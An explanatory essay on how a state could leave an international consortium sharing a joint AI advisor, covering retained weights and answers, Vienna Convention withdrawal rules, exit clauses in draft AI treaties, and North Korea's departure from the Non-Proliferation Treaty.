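# Leaving an international AI consortium: withdrawal, retained knowledge and breakout

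## The joint AI advisor and what a departing member could take

An international AI consortium is a group of states that own and run an advanced AI system together under a treaty. The simplest system they could own is a joint AI advisor, which only answers its members' questions and leaves officials to decide what to do with the answers. If those answers are better than any human expert's, a state that leaves loses advice it cannot replace by hiring experts. It also keeps what it has learned from years of asking questions, and the remaining members will want to know how soon it could build such a system alone. This is its breakout time, the time between deciding to build a restricted capability and having it.

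Nobody has set up such a consortium, and the existing AI blocs have other purposes. Pax Silica, which the United States leads, works on supply chains, while China's World AI Cooperation Organisation offers its members a voice in AI standards, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan has joined both. Some smaller powers want to go further. In autumn 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, and twenty countries and the EU issued a joint statement asking for controls on the most advanced models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls that statement "just a call to action".

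The idea is further along in written proposals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few months earlier, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed a partnership of mid-sized AI powers in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative. Both plans involve developing new models, and neither limits them to answering questions, so a joint AI advisor is narrower in scope than either project.

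### Ten states and one system

If ten states share an AI advisor, each has saved answers, which are the stored record of its exchanges with the advisor, and live access, which is the ability to keep asking. For example, one state's agriculture ministry might ask why a wheat disease is spreading in the north, get a long answer, try its recommendations, report back on the half that failed and ask again. The health, finance and defence ministries would do the same with their own problems. If 200 officials each asked 20 questions a day, 250 days a year, the state would collect a million answers annually. These numbers are invented, but a large civil service could easily exceed them.

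The advisor stores what it has learned in its model weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted bit by bit. To answer a question, chips convert the words into numbers, put them through many multiplications with the weights, turn the result into the next piece of text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The weights are an ordinary computer file, so anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the advisor without the consortium's agreement or knowledge.

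Compute means those specialised chips and the calculation done on them. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on the fact that training a model costs the same large sum however few people use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country. They project that a leading training run will go from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to over $20 billion, though they warn that the method behind these figures is shaky. A state that has left could probably still pay to run a model, but it joined the consortium because of the cost of training one.

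If the advisor runs in a central data centre, the ministries reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model on somebody else's machines. Whoever controls those machines can cut off access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a recent example. The American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction.

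The order covered only foreign nationals, but LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the company disabled both models for all its users. A plausible reason is that a company with hundreds of millions of customers cannot quickly tell which of them are foreign. A consortium with a separate account for each ministry would not have that problem, so it could presumably cut off one state without interrupting the other nine. But Anthropic complied with its government's order despite disagreeing with it, so a consortium whose machines are in one member's country might lose live access because of a decision by that member's government, without the other members getting a vote.

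### What the member holds on its last day

A departing member could hold up to seven kinds of thing. No treaty classifies them, and the classification in the table is an inference from what each thing physically is.

| What the member holds | Can the others switch it off? | Can the member hand it back? | What stays in people's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | Yes, at once | There is nothing to return | A feel for which questions pay off |
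| A share of the weights | No, unless encryption makes the share useless alone | Yes, but nobody can rule out a copy | Nothing: the list is far too long |
| Chips on its soil | Only if the hardware has a remote lock | Yes, if the host lets them go | How to run a data centre |
| Saved answers | No, once they sit on the member's own machines | Yes, with the same doubt about copies | The gist of what officials read |
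| Trained staff | No | Only foreigners on loan | Everything they learned |
| Knowledge of methods | No | Manuals and code, yes | Whatever the manuals leave out |
| Products already built | Only those that query the advisor as they run | Rarely | How they work |

Whether a member has any weights at all depends on how the consortium shares its model. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European research institution that would publish the weights of its early models openly. Once models became too risky to publish, the institution would license their weights to approved firms. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and give users only the models' answers. Abecassis and colleagues leave the same choice to the founding members and assume licensing for illustration.

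A former member with a full licensed copy of the advisor can keep running the last version it received for as long as it has the chips. If the consortium ran the advisor centrally and only served its answers, the former member keeps no advisor. Forethought's plan falls in between, since each founding state would hold an encrypted piece that is useless by itself.

Whether a departing member could claim any chips depends on where the chips are. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so in a consortium of ten designed this way, several members would have no chips on their soil to claim if they left. A departing member that does host a data centre has a real asset, because the same chips can run or train other models. That asset has a limited life, though, as CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years.

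People are harder to deal with, partly because the consortium would want them to learn. CFG lists scientists and engineers carrying techniques back to their home institutions as a benefit of membership. Some of this knowledge is explicit, meaning it could be passed on as text, drawings or code. The rest is tacit, the skill and judgement that people pick up by practice or from practitioners and never fully put in writing. An exit clause can require a departing member to return a manual, but it cannot take away an engineer's habit of noticing early that a training run is going wrong.

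How much a member knows about methods also depends on what the consortium chose to share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* says that members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, put in capital, paid for what they used, and got investment returns, satellite service and access to technical information. A participant in a forum discussion of the paper suggested that an AGI project could share less than Intelsat did, giving members only some kinds of information.

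Abecassis and colleagues would instead have members share the intellectual property they develop together, including industrial secrets. They add in their memo that leading AI laboratories rely on trade secrets much more than on patents. Sharing secrets makes departure messier, because only a promise of confidentiality protects a secret that an engineer already knows. A patent licence, by contrast, can end with membership, and a court can tell from a product whether someone is still using the invention.

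After leaving, a member can keep using only the products that no longer need the advisor. A hospital system that sends each difficult scan to the advisor fails when live access ends, but a wheat variety that the agriculture ministry bred using the advisor's answers can still be grown. Saved answers also remain usable, and the state can train its own model on them. Training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation.

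### Withdrawal, expulsion and quiet defection

A member can choose when to withdraw, so it has time to prepare. In the months before it gives notice, it can ask the joint advisor every question it expects to need answered and store the replies. A minimum term would at least delay this. Member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many AI proposals take as their model, commit to at least seven years of funding. After that, CFG notes, they are "in theory free to withdraw".

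In an expulsion, the other members choose the timing, so in principle they could close the leaver's accounts before it saves anything extra. CFG's plan is one of the few that provide for expulsion, and it sets out graduated penalties. A member that misbehaves first has its votes suspended, then has its access to sensitive technologies restricted. It faces expulsion only for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without authorisation or deliberately obstructing the institution's mission. These steps are fair to the accused member, but they also give it warning. A state that had lost its votes but still had live access would have every reason to copy what it could before that access was restricted.

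In a quiet defection, the member stays in the consortium. It pays its dues, attends meetings and keeps asking the advisor questions while it builds a rival system at home, perhaps with the advisor's help. It loses nothing listed in the table, and the other nine members have no event to react to. This seems the worst of the three cases for them, at least until they find out. They may also be able to infer little from the date a state formally leaves about when it started to prepare.

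### What the existing proposals provide

Forethought's project, with the working name "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in. Very large companies could too, but without votes.

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52 percent, so it can decide every ordinary question alone. The other eight founders hold 15 percent between them, less than 2 percent each on average. Another 10 percent goes to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale in stages. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or enforcing the agreement, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together just reach that with 67 percent, and no group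 can reach it without the United States. Forethought's outline also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty drops that condition.

The organisation owns the models and all other intellectual property from its work. Half of its compute is in the United States and half is in other founding states, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can access. Members promise not to train any model of their own with more than 10^27 operations without the organisation's approval. In return, they get a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips.

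The draft treaty has no article on withdrawal, none on expulsion and no terms for a departing member. Forethought did think about betrayal, and it meant the kill switches and the encrypted weights as a guard against an American seizure of the project. It also calls the whole proposal work in progress and expects to be wrong on the specifics, and the treaty is only an interim arrangement, so the gap may mean no more than that nobody had got to it yet. (Drafts of other kinds of AI agreement do contain withdrawal articles.)

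The draft has no exit clause. Read literally, it would treat a state that left as an ordinary non-member. If the state stayed below the training limit and attacked nobody, it would count as a country in good standing, receive a fraction of the profits and be allowed to buy API access to any models the organisation had opened up. It would lose its say in decisions and its right to buy advanced chips. If it trained a large model without permission, the others would shut it out of all AI-related trade. Together, these terms are a fairly strong deterrent. The draft leaves open what would happen to the former member's equity, the data centre on its territory and its piece of the weights.

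The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is looser and fixes no voting shares. Members would contribute money, chips, data or talent, and their licensing rights and access could grow with their contributions. The blueprint also sets no terms for a departing member. Abecassis and colleagues say they do not want to pre-empt the founders' choices. One reason they give for joining a partnership is that foreign companies supplying closed models can restrict, degrade or end their service at will. A state that left the partnership would face the same risk from its former partners.

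## The right to leave: exit clauses and notice periods

Neither Forethought's draft nor the blueprint currently has exit terms. If states signed a treaty without them, general treaty law would apply, most of which is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). The Convention's rules on leaving are defaults, so the founders of a consortium could replace them with almost any terms they liked.

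### A treaty without an exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty by following the treaty's own exit terms, or at any time with the consent of all the other parties. In a consortium of ten, a state could leave immediately if the other nine agreed.

Article 56 covers treaties with no exit terms. A party to such a treaty may not leave on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

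The drafters never agreed which treaties have that nature. In *Terminating Treaties* (2012), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer traces the argument to two British lawyers who reported to the UN's International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty without an exit clause should last until all its parties ended it, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock disagreed and proposed that states could leave treaties on trade, military co-operation, or scientific and technical co-operation, as well as the founding treaties of international organisations, but not treaties on boundaries, peace or disarmament. The Commission split over these categories and adopted the vague wording of Article 56 as a compromise.

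A treaty that only set up a joint AI advisor would fit two categories on Waldock's first list, scientific co-operation and the founding treaty of an organisation. Forethought's treaty is harder to classify because it also founds an organisation, but its limit on members' own training looks more like disarmament. Lawyers for a departing member and for the remaining members could therefore both cite Waldock. This is an inference, since no court has ruled on anything similar. The departing member probably could not drop the training limit and keep its live access, because the Convention presumes that a state leaves the whole treaty or none of it.

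Some governments have left organisations that had no exit clause. Helfer's examples include Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states, which left the World Health Organization. They soon came back, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of their missed dues. A consortium might find it harder to readmit a state on such terms if it had treated that state as a rival in the meantime.

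The lack of an exit clause in a treaty can also count against a state that wants to leave. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. The Committee reasoned in part that related treaties from the same period had exit clauses, so the omission could not have been an oversight. The same reasoning could apply to a consortium, since most of its founders would have signed plenty of treaties with exit clauses.

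If a state cannot withdraw under Article 56, it could try Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely case for an AI treaty is a state outside it gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That could be hard to call unforeseen, since he and others are already writing about it. With a joint advisor, a more ordinary change would be a private company selling a better one. Article 62 probably would not help the members then, because they would be paying for worse advice but their obligations would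 be the same.

It is also slow. The state has to notify the others, who normally get at least three months to object. If one does, the parties have twelve months to settle the matter before any of them can start formal conciliation. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months, so a dispute over who was ahead could last longer than the lead.

The default rule on expulsion is strict too. Under Article 60, the other parties can end a treaty with one state only if that state has committed a material breach and they all agree. In a consortium of ten, a single objection from the other nine members would block an expulsion. Withdrawing without a legal right to do so is itself a material breach, so a state that tried it would at least give the others grounds to expel it.

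It is unclear how far these defaults would bind a real consortium. The United States has never ratified the Convention, and Helfer notes that lawyers still debate whether Article 56 has become customary law, which would bind the United States even without ratification. The Convention also covers only treaties between states. If the European Union joined as a member in its own right, a 1986 sister convention would be the relevant text. Its rules on leaving are nearly identical, but it had not come into force when Helfer wrote.

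### Knowledge the member already has

Article 70 applies after a lawful withdrawal unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree to different terms. The state no longer has to perform the treaty from the date its withdrawal takes effect, but the withdrawal does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that carrying out the treaty had already created.

Suppose the agriculture ministry got its answer about the wheat disease in March and the state left in December. The ministry received the answer lawfully, while the treaty was in force. Article 70 does not mention knowledge, but the natural inference is that the state may keep and use the answer, and the same would apply to a million saved answers.

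A former member also keeps its old obligations. It would still owe unpaid dues, and *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) includes continuing responsibility for earlier violations among the legal consequences of leaving. If the state had copied the model weights in June against the rules, it would still be responsible for that after December.

It is less clear whether a treaty duty of secrecy, such as a duty to keep the consortium's training methods confidential, survives withdrawal. A former member could argue that keeping the methods secret was part of performing the treaty, so the duty ended with membership. The others could reply that each disclosure created a separate obligation, which Article 70 preserves. Both readings seem arguable, and a consortium would be unwise to depend on winning. It could avoid the dispute by stating in the treaty that the duty continues after exit, or by having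 each member sign a separate undertaking before it receives anything sensitive.

The Convention has a rule for undoing what states have done under a treaty, but it applies only where the treaty was void, for example because one state had forced another to sign. Under Article 69, a party can then require another to restore the earlier position "as far as possible". The drafters did not extend this rule to withdrawal. It would be of limited use to a consortium anyway, because officials cannot unlearn the answers they have read.

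Some treaties impose long duties on states that leave. Withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, takes effect a year after notice, but IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* explains that a survival clause protects existing investments for another 20 years. A consortium could adopt a similar clause that bans former members from passing on its methods or using saved answers for distillation. This would be harder to enforce, because an owner knows when a government seizes a power station and complains, while a former member could train a model on old answers in a closed building without anyone noticing.

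### The parts of an exit clause

An exit clause can specify the grounds for leaving, who judges those grounds, how much notice a state must give, and the state's duties during the notice period and afterwards. Most clauses leave some of these out. The table compares three arms-control treaties with the founding agreements of two scientific bodies, CERN and ITER (an experimental fusion reactor in France).

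| Agreement | Earliest exit | Grounds | Notice | Terms for after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | Supreme interests | Three months | None |
| New START | Any time | Supreme interests | Three months | None: the treaty ends for both sides |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any time | Supreme interests | 90 days | Duties under other international law continue |
| CERN Convention | After seven years | None needed | To the end of the next financial year | None on knowledge |
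| ITER Agreement | After ten years, never for the host | None needed | To the end of the next financial year | The leaver still pays its share of construction |

The three arms-control treaties use a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its highest interests. The state must name the events but does not need anyone's approval. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences. President Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Other governments can still dispute whether a withdrawal was valid, as they did with North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

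Finke's appendix lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires only three. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which he discusses alongside it, did require six. The error does not affect his own proposal of four months, which he derives in another way, but it matters for comparison because four months would be longer than the notice required by the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

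A treaty can restrict withdrawal further. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A consortium might want a similar rule, because war would give a member the most reason to take the advisor's military answers and leave. But a state that expected a war might then refuse to sign.

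The scientific bodies let members leave without giving a reason. Because they need money for long building projects, they require members to stay for a minimum period and then to give one to two years' notice, depending on when in the year they give it. A state that leaves ITER still owes its share of the construction cost, plus a share of the decommissioning cost if it leaves once the reactor is running. The host can never leave, presumably because the reactor is on its territory. A consortium with its main data centre in one country would also need to consider what happens if its host leaves, which would harm it more than it would harm ITER because the host could keep using the chips.

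Ordinary practice offers almost no precedent for a consortium that wants its secrets back. None of these five withdrawal articles requires a state to return anything or prove anything to the other members before it leaves. The state remains a member during the notice period. CERN would have little to ask for, because its convention requires it to publish its results. ITER's agreement expressly preserves rights that a member acquired before leaving, much as Article 70 does.

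A member can also stop co-operating without formally leaving. Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, alleging American non-compliance, but it did not withdraw, and the treaty later expired. A consortium member could similarly withhold money or refuse inspections while keeping its seat. Exit terms would not apply to it, so the consortium's treaty would need separate rules on when a member that has stopped contributing loses its live access.

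### Why states want a way out

A state may refuse to join a treaty it cannot leave, so making exit easier does not necessarily weaken a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why exit clauses might attract members. First, a state knows it can leave if others do or if conditions change. Second, a notice period protects it from other members leaving suddenly when it suits them.

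That second argument depends on the notice being fairly long, a point the study credits to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke places his four months at the 28th percentile of their data, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements had notice at least that long. The three months or so in the arms-control treaties is therefore short by general standards, perhaps because a government that feels threatened does not want to wait a year before it can rearm.

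A state wants a short notice period in case it decides to leave, but a long one in case another member does. Members would weigh these concerns differently. A small state whose hospitals depended on an advisor in another country would worry mostly about the host leaving. The host would worry less about other members leaving, and might want to be able to leave quickly itself. The consortium could set different notice periods for different members. ITER, whose host has no right to leave, is a precedent for treating the host separately.

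It is harder to say how much any of this increases membership. The environmental study presents the effect as a theory from earlier scholars. An AI consortium would also have an attraction that most environmental treaties lack, because a state that stayed out would not get the advisor's answers.

### Two drafts for limiting AI

The exit terms that people have drafted for AI agreements are for treaties that limit AI development. The most detailed are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors smaller ones down to 10^22. Members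 would have to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

Article XV of the draft lets a state withdraw under an ordinary supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice, but places unusual duties on it during that period. The state must help the coalition certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must either move its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a foreign site approved by the coalition's leaders or permanently disable them. After it leaves, any member with credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence may take "protective actions" against it. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, though the draft treats them as a last resort.

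So a state that leaves the organisation cannot recover the freedom it gave up by joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. The legal design is neat because the dismantling takes place while the treaty still binds the state as a member. The practical difficulty is that a government that has just declared its supreme interests in danger would have to spend the next year shipping out its most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea as a state that left a treaty and put up with the sanctions.

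A parallel version of the article, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the twelve-month period and the removal of chips, but an international agency receives the notice and supervises the removal. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the members of an executive council, initially the United States and China, also take part. A smaller state might find an agency easier to accept. It is hard to imagine either great power letting the other supervise the dismantling of its chips.

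A reader who discussed the draft with one of its authors online called the withdrawal terms "undercooked". He agreed that penalties for leaving were crucial but wanted them spelled out, and he asked why a superpower would hand power to a body from which it could never take it back. The author replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in those it had proposed. He mainly defended them by pointing to the draft's assumption that at least some world leaders are seriously worried about superintelligence and are keeping AI hardware away from non-members. Leaving would not be tempting, he argued, because members could get chips to run existing models, while a state outside the agreement would get none or would risk having its projects disrupted.

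The reader was still not persuaded that governments would sign. The author's defence is also weak on exit. It works while leaders stay frightened, but a state is most likely to leave when its leaders are no longer frightened or fear a rival more. The coalition would then have to rely mainly on the wording of the clause, which is the part the author has least confidence in.

Finke's proposal is much lighter. His agreement would cap the compute used to train a model and last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A member could leave over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, until then well behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction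 time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four, and Finke uses that figure.

The argument is easier to test with letters. Let *b* be the months the outsider needs to build and *d* the months before a member finds out. If the member gives notice at once and the notice period is *n*, it is free to start a larger training run *d + n* months after construction began. To start no later than the outsider, it needs

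*n ≤ b − d*

If *b* is 4 and *d* is 0, the longest safe notice is four months. This assumes the worst case for construction, a four-month build, and the best case for intelligence, in which the member learns of the project on the first day and decides to leave that day. If finding out and deciding took two months, only two months would be left for notice. With the same delay and a 12-month build, notice could be as long as ten months.

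The member may have more time than the formula suggests. Finke's outsider only draws roughly level with the leading members, who might have better methods and could stay ahead for a while even if they start late. The member could also have less time, because the formula assumes that the member has a suitable data centre ready, and Finke warns that construction times could fall. Four months is a reasonable first guess, but it is based on a single construction record and would need revising whenever somebody builds faster.

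He adds that he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But that treaty let a state give notice of withdrawal, without reasons, after a minimum period of about 14 years, and Japan did so. It better supports a long minimum term followed by a right to leave, which is roughly how CERN and ITER work.

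Finke's notice period is four months and MIRI's is twelve, mostly because they serve different purposes. Finke's is meant to let a member leave in time to respond to a threat, while MIRI's is meant to give the remaining members time to dismantle the leaver's chips. MIRI's coalition would also pressure the outsider Finke describes or, in the end, attack its data centre, so members would have less need to leave and race it. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and that they comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations.

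### Notice from a consortium that shares an advisor

A state that leaves either of those agreements gets back, or tries to get back, the right to build something, while a state that leaves a joint AI advisor loses a service. If the consortium had never restricted what members built at home, Finke's reason for short notice would mostly disappear, because a member alarmed by an outsider could start its own project without leaving. His reason would apply again if the members had also accepted a training limit, as they would under Forethought's plan.

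MIRI's certification only partly carries over, because inspectors can count chips and watch them leave the country but have no comparable check for saved answers or for what engineers know. Removing all of a departing member's AI chips would also be disproportionate in a consortium whose only purpose was to share advice, though it could reasonably ask for the return of chips it had paid for.

Notice gives the remaining members time to prepare, but how much depends on when the leaver starts building its own system. Suppose a state would need 18 months to build a comparable system alone and must give 12 months' notice. If it starts building only after it has left, the others have 30 months' warning from the day it gives notice. If it starts that day, they have 18 months, and the notice period has added no time. If it started six months before giving notice, they have 12. These numbers are invented,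 but the example suggests that a notice period needs a rule against building during it and a way to check compliance.

With a joint advisor, the departing member can also keep asking questions during the notice period, a problem neither draft had to solve. Under Article 70, a withdrawing state's rights and duties end only when its exit takes effect, so without a special rule it keeps live access until then. At the rate in the earlier ten-state example, it would get another million answers during twelve months' notice, or about 250,000 during three months', and could choose every question knowing that it was about to leave.

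A minimum term makes this worse. The Paris climate agreement barred states from giving notice in its first three years, then made them wait a year after notice before leaving. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, the earliest it could do so was November 2020. A consortium with the same terms might have to keep advising a state for more than three years after it had publicly decided to leave.

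The consortium could end live access on the day it receives notice. That would stop a departing state from collecting answers during the notice period, but every state would know the rule in advance and would collect them before giving notice. It would also leave a state that gave honest notice worse off than one that quietly defected, and the other members should fear quiet defection more. A better rule might restrict access by subject. Hospitals and farms could keep their access until the exit date, while access for questions about chip design, AI training or weapons would end at once. The advisor might still give useful help with AI training in answer to questions that looked like ordinary statistics, so some restricted help would still get through, though probably less than with full access.

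The treaty would also have to cover whether a member can revoke its notice. Under Article 68, a state can do so at any time before the notice takes effect. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a member could give notice, spend eleven months watching how the others reacted, and then revoke it and ask for its full access back.

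## North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that the old notice had only one day left to run. No other state has left the treaty. North Korea already held most of what it needed for a nuclear weapon when it left, and it tested one less than four years later.

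### From joining to the end of monitoring

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Du Preez and Potter (2003) write in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that North Korea signed grudgingly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. The state news agency, KCNA (2003), gave a similar account after the withdrawal. It added that Moscow had then agreed to supply three large reactors but got no further than a land survey.

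A new member has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspection. North Korea took more than six years, and its agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. Inspections began that May. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste inspectors analysed, which suggested that it had made more than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants, with IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

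The freeze lasted eight years and then collapsed in under three months. Kerr gives the dates in *North Korea Chronology*. On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered a second route to a bomb. North Korea later denied making this admission. On 14 November the American-led organisation that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was restarting its reactor.

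The IAEA (2002) announced that by 24 December 2002 North Korean staff had cut seals and interfered with surveillance equipment at the reactor and its fuel pond, the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the treaty with effect from the next day. By the time it gave the other members any formal warning, it already controlled, without inspectors present, everything it would need for breakout.

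### The one-day notice

Article X requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council. North Korea first gave notice on 12 March 1993, to take effect on 12 June, but suspended it on 11 June after talks with the United States. When it announced its withdrawal again nearly ten years later, it held that only one day of the original notice period remained.

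KCNA argued that others had accepted this reading. It quoted an American official who in December 1993 expressed "understanding" of North Korea's "unique status", and similar remarks by the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. The IAEA's chronology casts doubt on the claim about Blix. The agency demanded full inspections throughout, and in December 1993 Blix reported that the limited inspections North Korea allowed could no longer give any meaningful assurance.

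The text of the treaty also gives North Korea little support. Article X does not mention suspending a notice, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention covers revoking a notice but not pausing one. If the step in June 1993 amounted to a revocation, North Korea needed to give a new three months' notice in 2003. Du Preez and Potter note that North Korea agreed in the 1994 deal to remain a party to the treaty, which also suggests that it needed to give new notice.

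The three-month notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to act, and North Korea's one day of notice gave it none. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* traces the withdrawal clause to 1967, when American and Soviet negotiators took most of its wording from an earlier treaty on nuclear tests. They added requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Council and give its reasons. Brazil complained that these additions limited the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they did, but defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

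Du Preez and Potter describe a 2003 letter to the treaty's members in which North Korea blamed its withdrawal on its inclusion in President Bush's "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes. Bunn and Rhinelander therefore seem to be wrong that North Korea apparently felt no need to give reasons that year, since it regarded itself as only ending a suspension. In 1993 it had blamed a military exercise and the IAEA's demand for special inspections. The change of reasons is a further argument against that position, because new reasons suggest a new notice.

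None of this makes the withdrawal void. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, pointed out that the treaty's notice period is worded as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. A state that broke the promise might owe reparation to anyone it had harmed, but its withdrawal could still be valid. Le Mon (2006), in *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing*, concluded that the withdrawal probably took effect after three months, on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter called this the generally held view.

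The dispute therefore concerns only three months, but those months mattered because North Korea had restarted the reactor by the end of February and, by its own account, was already extracting plutonium.

### The inventory at Yongbyon

Almost all of North Korea's plutonium programme was at one site, Yongbyon. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium turns a little of the uranium into plutonium as it runs. Workers then remove the spent fuel rods and cool them in a pond. A reprocessing plant dissolves the rods and separates the plutonium chemically.

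The small reactor, rated at five megawatts of electricity, had run since 1986 and could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). North Korea built it itself, apparently from a published British design, and probably fuelled it largely from its own mines. Two larger reactors were unfinished. The chief engineer of the reprocessing plant told American visitors in 2004 that the country's own scientists and technicians had designed the plant and built it between 1986 and 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2004).

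The pond held some 8,000 spent fuel rods, which North Korea had unloaded from the reactor in 1994. The United States had helped store them safely, and the IAEA had monitored them until December 2002. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated in slides that the rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). The Congressional Research Service thought that was enough for five or six weapons, at about 5 kg each.

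These rods were North Korea's most valuable asset, because the reactor made 6 kg of plutonium a year and would have needed four or five years to replace what they contained. The US intelligence community also believed that North Korea had made enough plutonium for one or two weapons before 1994, but nobody outside the country could confirm it.

North Korea had been training nuclear scientists since the 1950s, at first with Soviet help, and by 2003 some of its staff had run a reactor for years. According to the Taipei Times (2004), Hecker told a Senate committee that the staff had the technical expertise for reprocessing and that the reprocessing plant was in good repair.

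### From the fuel pond to the first test

North Korea has given conflicting dates for the reprocessing. In April 2003 it told American diplomats in Beijing that it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods, which few people believed at the time. The Taipei Times later reported that North Korea claimed to have done the work between January and June 2003. By either account, North Korea would have taken no more than six months to separate the plutonium from the stored fuel.

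Siegfried Hecker and an unofficial American delegation made the first outside check on 8 January 2004. They found the spent-fuel pond empty and the reactor running. The Arms Control Association reported that his hosts let him handle a jar of what looked like plutonium metal, though he had no instruments to confirm it. According to VOA (2004), he told the Senate that he had seen evidence of plutonium production but was not convinced that North Korea could build a weapon. A year after leaving the treaty, North Korea probably had enough plutonium for several bombs but may still have lacked a working one.

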